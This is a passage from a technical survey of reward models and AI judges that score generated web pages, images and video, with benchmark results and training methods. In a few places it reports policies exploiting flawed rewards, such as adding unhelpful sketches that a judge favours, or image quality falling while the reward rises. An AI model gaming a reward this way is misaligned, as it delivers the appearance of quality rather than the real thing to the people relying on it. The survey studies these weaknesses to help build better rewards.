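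### One criterion at a time

Even with good evidence, a judge has to decide which differences matter. CriterAlign breaks that decision into parts without retraining the judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The model writes 16 to 20 criteria for the task, compares the two outputs on each one, and answers A, B, tie or "insufficient evidence". If a criterion is tied, the model splits it into up to two narrower ones and judges those. It repeats the comparisons with the order of the outputs swapped, and the software discards every verdict that changes. Finally, the model reads the remaining verdicts along with the original material and picks a winner or declares a tie.

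The judge also receives written guidance on how people's choices tend to differ from its own. To produce this guidance, Li, Cvejić and colleagues set aside a fifth of BigCodeReward. They recorded the judge's verdict and reasons for each pair, and had a language model guess the voter's reasons from the vote and any separate ratings of qualities such as correctness and design. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then read these records and described the recurring differences, in general and for each type of task. The guessed reasons are weaker evidence than the explanations annotators wrote for HelpSteer3, but the method works on data that has no written explanations.

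An invented example shows how the steps fit together. A user asks for a page to track household expenses, with a form, a category filter and a running total. Page A has attractive cards and colours, but its filter does nothing. Page B is plain, but all its features work. The judge receives the code and an initial screenshot of each page. The table follows a few of the judge's criteria.

| Criterion | Verdict with A first | Verdict with B first | Result |
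|---|---|---|---|
| The filter narrows the list | B | B | Counts for B |
| The page shows a running total | Tie | – | Split into the next two |
| The total updates after a deletion | B | B | Counts for B |
| The total is visible without scrolling | A | A | Counts for A |
| The page looks polished | A | A | Counts for A |
| The form is easy to understand | A | B | Discarded |

The judge chose whichever form came first, so that verdict can't be used to compare the forms. The other verdicts split two to two, so a simple count would end in a tie. Under guidance that people care more about a broken feature than about plain styling, the final judgment should go to B. But this depends on the filter verdict, which comes from reading the code. If page A's filter code has a subtle mistake, the judge may decide that both filters work, and none of the later steps would correct that error.

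Li, Cvejić and colleagues tested the method on the remaining 3,785 pairs, adding one component at a time.

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One overall judgment | 60.4 |
| Yes-or-no criteria, each output judged separately | 55.0 |
| Pairwise verdict on each criterion | 61.8 |
| Plus splitting of tied criteria | 62.2 |
| Plus general guidance | 63.6 |
| Plus removal of verdicts that flip | 64.6 |
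| Plus guidance for each type of task | 66.3 |

Rubrics made the judge worse when it applied them to each output separately. Several existing methods of this kind, tested with different ways of combining the criteria, scored between 47.5% and 55.0%, all below the single overall judgment. Ties are a likely reason, as they were in *CodeJudgeBench*, because a yes-or-no criterion can't separate two pages that both have a working form, even if one form is much easier to use.

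Splitting ties added only 0.4 points, which could be chance. Adding the guidance to the single overall judgment, without any criteria, raised accuracy from 60.4% to 64.4%, while using the criteria without the guidance raised it to 62.2%. The guidance adds about four points with or without the criteria, and the criteria add about two. Most of the improvement therefore comes from information about human preferences rather than from the additional written judgments. Little of it depends on having a stronger model write the guidance, since guidance that Qwen wrote for itself gave 65.2%.

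The individual verdicts were often unreliable. The swap test removed between a quarter and a third of them (the paper's two counts don't match) and affected 93% of the pairs. Before the test, the verdicts favoured A over B by 44.4% to 31.5%; afterwards, the split was nearly even. The procedure takes at least four model calls per pair, and more when criteria end in ties, while the overall judgment takes one.

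The paper's main example also shows that a judge can choose the better program without finding the decisive fault. The task is to print Rule 30, a pattern in which each new cell depends on three cells in the row above. The first program gets three of the eight possible combinations wrong, so it draws a different pattern. The overall judgment favoured it for its simplicity, while CriterAlign chose the second program, which is correct. The paper highlights the second program's coloured output, consistent treatment of the edges and fixed width, but neither its discussion nor the five criteria it lists mention the three wrong combinations. One of those criteria credits the second program with letting users change the number of rows while it runs, which neither program does.

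### A human baseline for web pages

In *WebDevJudge*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured how well people do the judges' task. They took votes from WebDev Arena, where users compare web pages made by two models, and had two experts judge 100 of the pairs again on the running pages. The experts agreed with each other on 65% of pairs and with the original voter on 53%. With ties excluded, the figures were 91.3% and 77.4%.

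To make the labels more consistent, the team gave annotators a list of yes-or-no tests for each request, covering the request's purpose and the page's appearance and behaviour. Their agreement rose to 92% with ties included. The final benchmark has 654 pairs, including 109 ties. Its labels record which page experts preferred after working through a checklist, so an ordinary user might choose differently.

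People matched these labels 84.6% of the time. The best model judge, GPT-4.1, matched them 70.3% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 70.2%, both when comparing the pages side by side. When GPT-4.1 scored each page separately, its accuracy fell to 60.9%. CriterAlign reached 68.7% on this benchmark with guidance taken from BigCodeReward, compared with 65.0% for its single overall judgment.

Code was better evidence than a single screenshot. GPT-4.1 scored 69.6% with only the code, 60.6% with only the initial screenshot and 70.3% with both. Across five vision-language judges, adding the screenshot to the code raised scores by 0.3 to 2.6 points. The gain on web design in BigCodeReward was also small. A screenshot can't show most of a page's functions, while the code contains at least an attempt to implement them.

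Li, Zheng and colleagues also tried an agent that operated the page. One model planned the tests, a second clicked through them and a third summed up the results. The agent scored each page on its own, so it is fairer to compare it with judges that did the same than with pairwise judges. It reached 60.6%, about level with GPT-4.1 when that model also scored pages individually, and well below the best pairwise judges.

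A separate set of 502 tests of whether particular page functions work shows why neither approach is reliable. GPT-4.1, reading the code, recognised 90.0% of the working functions, but 27.9% of those it called working were broken. It tended to accept code that looked relevant. Of the functions the agent called working, 17.6% were broken, but it recognised only 70.3% of the working ones because it sometimes failed to operate them and concluded that they were broken. Each was right 75.1% of the time. Counting a function as working if either judged it to be working raised agreement on the main benchmark by just over one point.

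Both kinds of judge also took requirements too literally. In one case, a checklist asked for a row of stars to rate a "Demonstration", but the page labelled its row "Presentation". The instructions allowed equivalent features, and the human annotator accepted the row, but the language model and the agent both rejected it.

### Newer judges that operate the page

The agents of 2026 are better at using a computer than earlier ones. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 6,858 pairs of web applications, with votes from users who had tried them for one to ten minutes. An agent based on GPT 5.6 Luna took up to 30 steps in each application, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last. A judge then received the code, the screenshots and the agent's notes. The team removed ties and averaged over both orders of each pair, so random guessing would score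 50%.

With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, accuracy was 65.6% from the code alone, 67.6% with a screenshot and 69.1% with the interaction trace. GPT 5.6 Luna's accuracy did not differ significantly between the three. Chi and colleagues suspect that it reads code well but makes poor use of images. The earlier InternVL3 results also suggested that better evidence helps only judges that can interpret it.

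These scores are closer to the human level than they look. On the older WebDev Arena pairs, excluding ties, experts matched the original voter only 77.4% of the time. That figure comes from at most 100 pairs and from different pages, but it suggests that a judge scoring 69% may be only about eight points below an expert.

A scalar reward model with 9 billion parameters, which wrote no critique, did slightly better. It was trained on 20,160 earlier votes from the same site and reached about 70% with interaction traces (the paper gives both 70.2% and 70.8%). It reached 69.0% without seeing the code. For predicting these votes, a model trained on a moderate amount of directly relevant preference data did at least as well as a larger model that wrote out its judgment.

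Interaction helps more when a model has to judge whether a program works. The team collected 412 requirements for browser games, such as the player being able to stand on platforms, and had a person check whether each game met them. GPT 5.6 Sol, a stronger model than Luna, identified 63.0% of the unmet requirements from the code and 71.1% when it could play the game. Either way, it correctly identified more than 90% of those that were met.

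### Rewards that run the page

To train a policy, the developer has to turn this evidence into a number for every output. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback*, combine three scores:

reward = 0.1 · execution + 0.8 · appearance + 0.1 · interaction

The execution score is 1 if the page passes a basic syntax check and −1 if it doesn't. For appearance, GPT-5 looks at a screenshot of the full page and awards up to 40 points for following the request, 30 for looks and readability, and 30 for structure. It also writes a short justification, which is not used in the reward. For interaction, an agent based on GPT-4o tries up to three important elements and gives a point for each one that responds correctly.

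The weights make this reward depend mainly on appearance. If the last two scores each ranged from 0 to 1, a page on which nothing worked would beat a fully working one once its appearance scored 13 points higher out of 100. Xiao and colleagues limit the agent's influence because it often fails at its task, and the page loses a point when it does.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter model using GRPO and compared it with a version whose reward came from static scores of the HTML alone. The full reward raised the appearance score on their benchmark from 79.0 to 81.9 and the number of successful interactions per page from 0.71 to 1.04. However, the benchmark uses the same kinds of agents as the reward, so the model was evaluated by a method much like the one used to train it.

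People checked both the GPT judge and the trained model. Ten raters compared 200 pairs of pages, with ties allowed. They agreed with each other 68.7% of the time, and the judge agreed with them 80.9% of the time. When raters agree this often, a judge scored against their individual votes can reach at most about 82%, so this judge would have to pick the most popular answer almost every time to score 80.9%. The pages came from ten models of very different ability, which probably made many pairs easy to judge.

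In a second comparison on 100 requests, people preferred the trained model's pages more than 55% of the time over those of two open models with around 30 billion parameters. The trained model was nearly even with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The raters didn't compare it with the version trained on the simpler reward, so their votes don't show how much the agents contributed to it.

*WebUIProof* (2026) describes a similar reward, which adds together a screenshot score, an agent's success rate and a bonus for richer code. The bonus discourages pages that look fine but do nothing, though it could also encourage needless complexity. *WebCoder* (2026) uses a judge that operates the page and checks each requirement. To test the judge, annotators with front-end experience compared 160 pairs of pages. They disagreed with it mostly about interaction, such as whether a filter worked. But they saw only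 screenshots and couldn't check the behaviour that the judge had tested, so the judge had better evidence for those requirements.

Chi and colleagues instead trained a policy with their scalar reward model, using traces without code. To save money, they had software click at random on likely elements, which ruled out games. The policy wrote 35.7% less code than one trained on a code-only reward, and 88.5% of its pages built successfully, compared with 81.3%. A reward model that isn't given the code can't directly favour longer code. Among pages that worked, the policy's win rate against the original model was 6.7 points higher than the code-only policy's, according to an automatic judge calibrated on the site's data.

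Some developers validate such rewards by checking whether they rank models in the same order as people do, which is much easier than matching people's judgments of individual outputs. Xiao and colleagues' benchmark ranked ten models almost exactly as the voting site Design Arena did, with a correlation of 0.98. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a judge applied a rubric to code and screenshots. Its rankings of eight models had a correlation of 0.81 to 0.91 with people's rankings, yet it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. The version that best matched people's ranking agreed with them least often on individual comparisons. As with the human voters in *Whose Gold?*, agreement on a ranking can hide many disagreements about individual outputs, and these matter because GRPO compares individual outputs.

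### Revising a page from critiques of its screenshot

A critique can also improve a page without any training. In *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* (Sansford, Law and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked at a screenshot of a page and described what was wrong with it. A second model turned the description into advice about the code, and the language model that had written the page then rewrote the code. The cycle ran three times.

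A vision-language judge scored every version from 1 to 10 on four qualities, two from the screenshot and two from the code, and averaged the four scores. On 200 pairs from WebDev Arena with a clear human preference, this judge scored the preferred page higher 69.5% of the time and tied the two pages 8.5% of the time. A judge that gave one overall score scored the preferred page higher 48.5% of the time and tied the pages 28.5% of the time. If each tie counts as half correct, the results are 73.8% and 62.8%, so about half of the first judge's apparent advantage comes from fewer ties.

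Three cycles of critique and revision raised the average score of a 14-billion-parameter model from 5.24 to 5.69, or 8.7%. Asking the model to revise its page without a critique raised the score by 1.5%, so the content of the critiques accounts for most of the gain. Keeping the best version of each page raised it by 17.8%, but the same judge chose and scored the versions, so part of that gain comes from scores that were high by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score also rose, by 6.1%, after three cycles of critiquing its own pages. No human raters scored the revised pages.

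The critiques reflected what the critic could see. Of 7,300 sampled critiques, 42.8% were mainly about visual polish, 25.6% about missing elements and only 4.4% about interactivity. The page-writing model was also instructed to avoid pop-ups and make all content visible in one screenshot, so its pages suited the critic unusually well. Over the three cycles, the small model's pages came to look better, but its code quality score fell slightly, from 4.92 to 4.76. The amount of text generated and read per page also grew, from about 2,600 tokens to 45,800.

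An agent that uses a program gives better feedback on faults in the program's behaviour. Chi and colleagues had GPT 5.6 Luna repair broken requirements in games and check its own work up to five times. It fixed 75.5% of them when it could play the game between attempts and 55.4% when it could only reread the code. Both percentages are approximate because GPT 5.6 Sol, rather than a person, judged which repairs had worked, and it misses some faults and occasionally rejects features that work.

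## Judging generated images and video

People judge a generated image on whether it shows what the prompt asked for and on how it looks, and these can conflict. If a user asks for a photo of four stop signs, one image may be sharp and well lit but contain only three, while another has all four but looks distorted. People will disagree about which is better.

Human raters' votes don't record whether they chose an image for its fidelity to the prompt or for its looks. A reward model also can't check an image by running it, as it could a web page. It has to compare the image with the prompt, for example by counting the signs in the image.

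### Prompted judges and scalar models

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on outputs from 23 models and agents. It has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: generating an image from text, editing an image, producing text and images together (such as an illustrated story), and reasoning about images.

For the first three tasks, the team had nine vision-language models judge every pair in both orders, and dropped pairs on which at least 90% of the 18 verdicts agreed. Three annotators then scored each output in the remaining pairs on how faithfully it followed the prompt and how good it looked, and then gave an overall preference. The team dropped pairs where the annotators' ratings were far apart or averaged close to the middle of the scale, which left about half of the 5,900 rated pairs. The annotators agreed 95.6% of the time on the pairs that were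 left.

The two filters widen the gap between people and models, because one removed pairs that are easy for models and the other removed pairs that are hard for people. Reviewers at the annotation company also looked into disagreements and corrected some ratings. The 95.6% is therefore a fair target only for these pairs.

For the reasoning task, by contrast, annotators checked each output separately. The team then paired outputs that had correct answers and sound reasoning with outputs that had wrong answers or flawed reasoning, so the labels reflect correctness rather than taste.

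The table gives accuracy in percent, with half credit for verdicts that flip.

| Judge | Text to image | Editing | Text and images together | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 71.3 | 75.1 | 66.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.8 | 68.2 | 67.0 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 51.9 |
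| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.4 | 57.1 | 48.4 | 47.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro averages 76.3% and GPT-5 averages 72.2%, but much of that difference comes from the reasoning task. On the three tasks with preference labels, they average 75.2% and 72.9%. Gemini 3 Pro was released in November 2025, so current models may well score higher.

The judges did best where errors are easy to identify. Gemini 3 Pro scored 84.6% on edits that mostly involve text, such as the lettering on a poster, and 68.5% on edits that combine several input images. People may disagree more about whether an object blends naturally into a new scene than about whether a word is misspelled.

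On the text-to-image pairs, specialised reward models did worse than Qwen3-VL-32B did with prompting alone. Four scalar models trained on human preferences scored 54.0% (ImageReward), 54.7% (HPSv2), 58.6% (PickScore) and 60.2% (HPSv3). UnifiedReward, a generative model also trained on human preferences, scored 59.8%. The training did help, since HPSv3 and UnifiedReward were built on the older and smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 50.4% when prompted as a judge.

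Hu and colleagues suggest that the specialised models are out of date, because several were trained on images from much older generators. The editing results fit this explanation. EditReward, a 2025 scalar model for single-image edits, scored 67.2% on such edits, slightly above Qwen3-VL-32B's 66.4%. As with web pages, recent and relevant preference data can apparently make up for a smaller model.

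### Similar outputs and irrelevant images

Judges are less accurate when both outputs come from the same generator. On text-to-image pairs, Gemini 3 Pro scored 70.4% when both images came from the same generator and 79.7% when they came from different ones. GPT-5 scored 66.8% and 75.6%. The gap was similar for editing and slightly larger for text and images together, where GPT-5 scored 69.4% and 82.1%.

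Similar outputs are harder to compare, as they were for the text judges that Feng, Wang and colleagues tested. The lower figures are the relevant ones for training with GRPO.

On the reasoning task, the judges favoured answers that contained images, such as a sketch drawn while solving the problem. GPT-5 chose correctly 88.2% of the time when only the correct answer had an image, but 38.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing, when only the wrong answer did. GPT-4.1's results work out at about 85% and 12%. Gemini 3 Pro was less affected, with a gap of 17.9 points (its detailed results imply about 16). A policy trained with such a judge could raise its reward by adding sketches that don't help solve the problem.

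Asking the judge several times barely helps. With a majority vote over nine judgments, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two Gemini 2.5 models gained about one percentage point. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most, rising from 71.3% to 72.5%, or about 14 of the 1,200 test pairs. The Qwen3-VL models didn't improve. The judges evidently repeat most of their errors from one judgment to the next, as they do with averaged critiques.

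Even so, a judge's accuracy on the benchmark is a good guide to how well it will do at best-of-n selection. Hu and colleagues had seven judges choose among eight outputs through knockout tournaments. The more accurate judges chose outputs that scored higher on separate benchmarks, with a correlation above 0.8 for every task and generator. Using GPT-5 as the judge raised the image generator FLUX's score on one set of prompts from 73% to 79%.

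### Reading the picture correctly

HPSv3's 60.2% doesn't show whether the model misjudges looks or misreads the image. Su and colleagues separated the two by testing reward models on images that each had two captions, only one of which was true. Since both captions go with the same image, its looks can't affect the choice. Some false captions swap the attributes of two objects, while others change a position or a number.

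They test "visual reasoning", which here means reading a picture correctly and doesn't require the model to write anything. HPSv3 and the reward model they trained both return a single number.

The table compares HPSv3 with its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The base model's score is the probability that it answers "Yes" when asked whether a picture is a good image of the caption. ImageRewardDB is a set of human preferences between generated images.

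| Test | Base model | HPSv3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences (ImageRewardDB) | 56.6 | 66.8 | +10.2 |
| Visual understanding, average | 89.4 | 76.5 | −12.9 |
| Same words, different arrangement | 83.4 | 66.9 | −16.6 |
| Swapped attributes | 95.7 | 72.1 | −23.5 |
| Positions of objects | 97.0 | 85.9 | −11.0 |

Preference training made the model better at predicting votes and worse at checking whether an image matches its prompt. More data of the same kind is unlikely to fix this, since HPSv3 was already trained on over a million pairs.

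Su and colleagues explain the loss by splitting the reward into two parts:

reward(image, prompt) = look(image) + match(image, prompt)

The look of an image is its average reward over many possible prompts, and the match is whatever remains for a particular prompt. In an ordinary preference pair, the prompt is the same and the images differ, so the gap between the rewards is

[look(chosen) − look(rejected)] + [match(chosen) − match(rejected)]

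The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on each image's total score, so if the chosen image is both sharper and more faithful to the prompt, the model can learn to predict the vote from sharpness alone.

Their remedy, CrossPairs, adds training pairs that share an image and differ in the prompt. The look is then the same on both sides and cancels, leaving

match(image, true prompt) − match(image, false prompt)

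For an image of a red mug with black liquid, the false prompt might be "a black mug with red liquid". The model can lower its loss only by identifying which object has which colour. The team could make such pairs without collecting new votes by converting existing question-and-answer datasets about images.

A 2-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 119,765 ordinary pairs from ImageRewardDB and 37,444 pairs with a shared image scored 66.3% on human preferences, the same as a version trained on the ordinary pairs alone. The average score on visual understanding was 78.4% without the shared-image pairs and 85.3% with them, close to the base model's 85.4%. However, the score on one of the two tests of spatial relations fell from 78.9% to 74.5%.

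The visual tests have the same format as the extra training pairs, so part of that gain might come from practice with the format. A separate test, MJ-Bench, avoids this problem by having the model pick which of two generated images better fits a prompt and comparing its choices with human labels. The extra pairs raised accuracy on MJ-Bench by 5.6 points overall and by 8.9 points on counting.

The equal scores on human preferences also show that preference accuracy is a poor measure of fidelity, because two reward models can predict votes equally well even when one is much worse at recognising what an image shows. The difference appears when developers use the models. For example, a generator trained with HPSv3 produced a photorealistic portrait on a black background when asked for a flat vector logo on a white one. In another test, reward models chose among 50 images from the generator FLUX.1-Schnell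 for prompts about objects, colours, positions and numbers. The CrossPairs model chose a correct image 78.1% of the time, compared with 75.7% for the next-best reward model.

Su and colleagues tried two gentler methods, updating fewer weights and averaging the trained weights with the original ones, but neither preserved much visual understanding. Training the probability of Yes directly, without a reward head, preserved most of it but lowered preference accuracy by about two points. A generative readout may therefore preserve more of the base model's abilities, even when the model writes no critique.

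### Reasoning about two images

UnifiedReward-Think writes out its reasoning before it chooses between two outputs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, built it from UnifiedReward in three stages. They first trained the model to imitate about 5,000 GPT-4o judgments of image pairs, all with verdicts that matched the human label. The model then judged a much larger set of pairs, including video, and they trained it on the judgments with correct verdicts. Finally, they trained it on the pairs it had got wrong using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with one point for the right format and one for the right verdict.

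To tie the verdict to the critique, the judge scores both images on several qualities, such as fidelity to the prompt and realism, and chooses the one with the higher total. If image A gets 8 and 6 and image B gets 6 and 9, the verdict should be B, by 15 to 14. This keeps the verdict consistent with the scores, but the scores can still be wrong.

The table shows accuracy on pairs without ties. GenAI-Bench contains human preferences for both images and video, and VideoGen-RewardBench only for video.

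| Version | GenAI-Bench, images | GenAI-Bench, video | VideoGen-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward | 70.9 | 77.2 | 79.3 |
| Verdict training without reasoning | 71.3 | 78.4 | 79.5 |
| After imitating GPT-4o | 68.6 | 75.3 | 76.8 |
| After training on its own correct judgments | 72.0 | 78.9 | 79.7 |
| After GRPO, with written reasoning | 72.5 | 82.3 | 80.5 |
| The same final model, verdict only | 71.9 | 81.6 | 79.9 |

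The last two rows use the same weights, so the difference between them isolates the effect of writing a critique before the verdict. The critique adds 0.6 or 0.7 points. On GenAI-Bench video, the full model scores 5.1 points higher than UnifiedReward, and it still scores 4.4 points higher when it gives its verdict without writing a critique first.

Training with reasoning seems to matter more than writing the reasoning out each time. The final model beats the version trained only on verdicts by 3.9 points on GenAI-Bench video and by about one point on the other two tests. But the verdict-only version also skipped training on GPT-4o's judgments and on the model's own correct judgments, so the extra data and training may explain part of the difference.

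The training that produced these gains also made the model worse at recognising ties, because the data contained none. When the test includes ties, the final model's direct verdicts score 57.8% on GenAI-Bench video, compared with 60.7% for UnifiedReward.

UnifiedReward-Think also works poorly outside the pairwise format. Su and colleagues prompted it to rate single images, an unfamiliar task but one more convenient for reinforcement learning. Despite its long critiques, it scored 53.6% on ImageRewardDB and 69.6% on visual understanding, compared with 60.0% and 77.2% for the original UnifiedReward.

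### Reasons inferred from known preferences

*RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge that can compare two images or score one alone. The preference datasets had no explanations, so a larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, wrote them.

The teacher model receives the request, both images and the human choice. It writes a critique that scores each image from 1 to 4 on fidelity to the text, visual and physical quality, rendered text and, for edits, fidelity to the original image. The teacher must then predict the human choice from the request, the images and the critique alone. About 72% of the critiques pass this check, and the team discards the rest. An 8-billion-parameter student based on Qwen3-VL-8B then learns to write the remaining critiques without seeing the human choice.

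The team derives these steps from a standard inequality for hidden variables. Let x be the request and the two images, y the human choice and z the critique. Then

log P(y | x) ≥ E[log P(y | x, z)] − KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ P(z | x))

Here P is the student and q is the teacher, which is given the human choice. The first term on the right is the average log-probability of that choice given the teacher's critiques, which the filter is meant to raise. The second term measures how far the teacher's critiques are from those the student would write without being given the choice, and imitation training reduces it. Raising the right-hand side raises a lower bound on how well the student predicts human choices.

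The derivation doesn't guarantee that the reasons are true. Each critique names a winner on every aspect, so the teacher can probably recover the choice from those lines. The check will catch a critique that doesn't follow the hint, but it can pass one that gives a false reason for the right choice. The student may then learn to report flaws that aren't in the image.

The student needs further examples to learn to score single images. The teacher creates these by giving each image its own score, which can include decimals, using the pairwise comparison as a hint about what to look for. The student trains on both the pairwise and single-image examples, which come from 30,000 editing pairs and 50,000 text-to-image pairs.

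The table compares the resulting model with the untrained student, the teacher and a student trained by plain distillation, which imitated the teacher on the same amount of data but did not use the known preferences.

| Judge | RewardBench 2, text to image | RewardBench 2, editing | GenAI-Bench, text to image | GenAI-Bench, editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 59.4 | 61.7 | 55.1 | 50.1 |
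| Plain distillation | 57.4 | 65.6 | 59.3 | 62.8 |
| RationalRewards | 64.2 | 70.3 | 69.8 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, the teacher | 64.1 | 67.3 | 66.9 | 76.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 73.1 | 80.5 |

RationalRewards beats plain distillation by 4.7 to 17.3 points and matches or beats its teacher on all four tests. The human choices must therefore have added information beyond what the teacher provided.

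Wang, Wei and colleagues conclude that the structured critiques account for the gain over distillation, but their comparison doesn't isolate the critiques' effect because the method also adds 80,000 human preferences. A better control would be a scalar model trained from the same base on the same preferences. The nearest available comparison is between two models based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On the text-to-image pairs of *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, a version of RationalRewards scored 62.3% and HPSv3, a scalar model, scored 60.2%. That difference of 21 pairs out of 1,000 could be chance, although RationalRewards used far fewer preference pairs in training.

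### Using the critiques to improve images

The team then used RationalRewards to train three image generators with a reinforcement learning method that compares several images for each prompt. They repeated the training with a scalar reward called MultiReward and with Qwen3-VL-32B as a prompted judge. The table gives overall scores on UniGenBench++, a benchmark of how well images follow prompts.

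| Reward | FLUX.1-dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.0 | 60.7 | 78.4 |
| MultiReward (scalar) | 60.1 | 62.6 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 66.5 | 66.7 | 80.2 |
| RationalRewards | 70.3 | 70.6 | 82.6 |

RationalRewards did better than its teacher with all three generators, even though the two reward models are almost equally accurate on text-to-image pairs. Wang, Wei and colleagues attribute this to its steadier scores. A general model may give two equally good images noticeably different scores, which adds noise to the reward.

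The scalar reward lowered Qwen-Image's score, and in the team's sample images the quality visibly declined while the reward kept rising. The team argues that a reward model is harder to exploit if it has to justify each score. These runs can't confirm that, because the two reward models also differ in size, training data and the qualities they were meant to measure. RationalRewards writes critiques and scores rendered text separately, but training with it still lowered Stable Diffusion's result on text from 15.2 to 10.1, while the scalar reward raised that result to 21.8.

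A critique can also improve an image without training the generator. RationalRewards scores the generated image on each aspect and describes what is wrong. If any score is below 3, it suggests a better prompt and the generator makes one more image. The critique takes about 0.4 seconds per image, whereas training one generator took about 384 GPU-hours.

Wang, Wei and colleagues compared this with a tool that rewrites the prompt before the image is generated. The results below are from PICA-Bench, which tests whether edits respect physical effects such as reflections.

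| Method | FLUX.1 Kontext | Qwen-Image-Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 41.1 | 49.7 |
| Rewriting without seeing an image | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Rewriting after a critique | 48.1 | 55.7 |
| Training with RationalRewards | 44.3 | 54.1 |

Rewriting the prompt without seeing an image gives more than half of the improvement for FLUX.1 Kontext and about a fifth for Qwen-Image-Edit. The rest may come from seeing the first attempt, although the two kinds of rewriting used different models. The team suggests that generators can often make better images than they do from vague prompts.

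On ImgEdit-Bench, prompt revision raised FLUX.1 Kontext's score from 3.52 to 4.01, compared with 3.84 after training. The 4.01 may include the effect of training, because the paper describes revision as an alternative to training in some places and as an addition to it in others.

### A rubric for every image

RationalRewards judges every image on the same few aspects, whereas the Thinking Reward Model from *Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) first writes a checklist for each case. For a generated image, the checklist usually has 8 to 14 yes-or-no questions. Two or three are about aesthetics, two or three are about technical quality, and the rest are about the prompt, such as whether the right number of people appear. The model answers each question, summarises the answers and gives a score from 0 to 10.

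The final score can differ from the sum of the checklist points, because the model may also count flaws that the checklist missed and gives zero if the main subject is absent. By design, most of the points are for matching the prompt, so people who care mainly about looks may disagree with the score.

The checklist depends on the image as well as the prompt, so the model can add a point about a deformed hand when the image contains one. But two images for the same prompt can get different checklists, which makes their scores harder to compare. For text, Feng, Wang and colleagues had reduced inconsistencies by reusing one rubric for every comparison instead.

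Bai and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on about 48,000 cases. A teacher model wrote the checklists and judgments, and human experts reviewed them. The team then used about 4,000 preference pairs to refine the scores.

For this last step they first tried a reward based on the Bradley-Terry model. It always pays more for a wider gap, even when the order is already right, so the scores drifted towards the two ends of the scale. Their alternative pays only for a sufficient gap. The model judges each image in a pair eight times, without seeing the other image. A judgment of the preferred image earns 1 if

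its score − mean score of the other image > m

and 0 otherwise. For the other image, a judgment earns 1 if its score is more than m below the preferred image's mean. The margin m is 0.05 for generated images and 0 for edits, on a normalised scale.

Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 1 and, to keep the example short, the model judges each image four times.

| Image | Scores | Mean | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
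| Preferred | 0.7, 0.6, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.65 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| Other | 0.6, 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |

GRPO treats all eight judgments as one group. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so the three successful judgments get an advantage of about +1.29 and the others about −0.77. A score of 1.0 for the preferred output would have earned no more reward than 0.7 did, so the reward doesn't encourage exaggerated scores.

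The paper's main result for text-to-image pairs in *Multimodal RewardBench 2* is 67.9%, which excludes the 20.7% of pairs where both images got the same score. With half credit for ties, the result is 63.9%, about level with RationalRewards (64.2%) and Qwen3-VL-32B (64.1%). By the same measure, the untrained model scored 53.5%, and the model before preference training 62.8%. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning to write and apply checklists in line with the teacher's and experts' standards, and only about one point came from the preference pairs.

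On editing pairs, the model scored 58.2%, compared with 70.3% for RationalRewards. The untrained model scored 30.9%, far worse than guessing, which suggests that the test counts ties as errors. If so, the model and RationalRewards are closer than their scores imply.

Bai and colleagues chose to score images one at a time partly to keep down the cost of training a generator. Their tests suggest that these scores also provide a useful signal. They trained the image editor SenseNova-U1.5 once with the Thinking Reward Model and once with EditScore, a reward model with eight times as many parameters. The editor scored 4.52 and 4.51 respectively on ImgEdit-Bench. After 300 steps, the spread of rewards within each group had shrunk by 15% with the Thinking Reward Model and by 51% with EditScore. A wider spread can help GRPO distinguish good images from bad ones, provided the differences aren't noise.

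### Fetching more frames from a video

A judge may miss a flaw in a video because it never receives the frames that show it. A single frame takes up about 500 tokens, so developers usually give the judge only a small sample of frames. If a character's hand disappears for half a second between two sampled frames, reasoning about those frames will not reveal it.

*VR-Thinker* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the judge eight video frames to start with. The judge writes initial notes and a provisional answer, and can then request other frames before giving its final answer. To save space, older frames drop out of its input after a few rounds, leaving only its notes on them. The judge can therefore examine a long video in parts, but a mistake in its notes becomes hard to correct once the frames are gone.

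The training reward depends on the judge's verdicts on three qualities, such as realism of motion, and on its overall choice. Each of these four judgments has three possible values, giving 81 combinations, so a guess is much less likely to earn the full reward. A bonus applies if the judge's answers improve as it sees more frames. The bonus depends on how much better the last answer is than the first, so a poor first answer also makes it larger.

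VR-Thinker, which fetches extra frames, scored 80.5% on VideoGen-RewardBench and 82.3% on GenAI-Bench video. UnifiedReward-Think got the same two scores without fetching any frames, so these results give no evidence that fetching frames helps.

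## Agreement with the reasoning switched on and off

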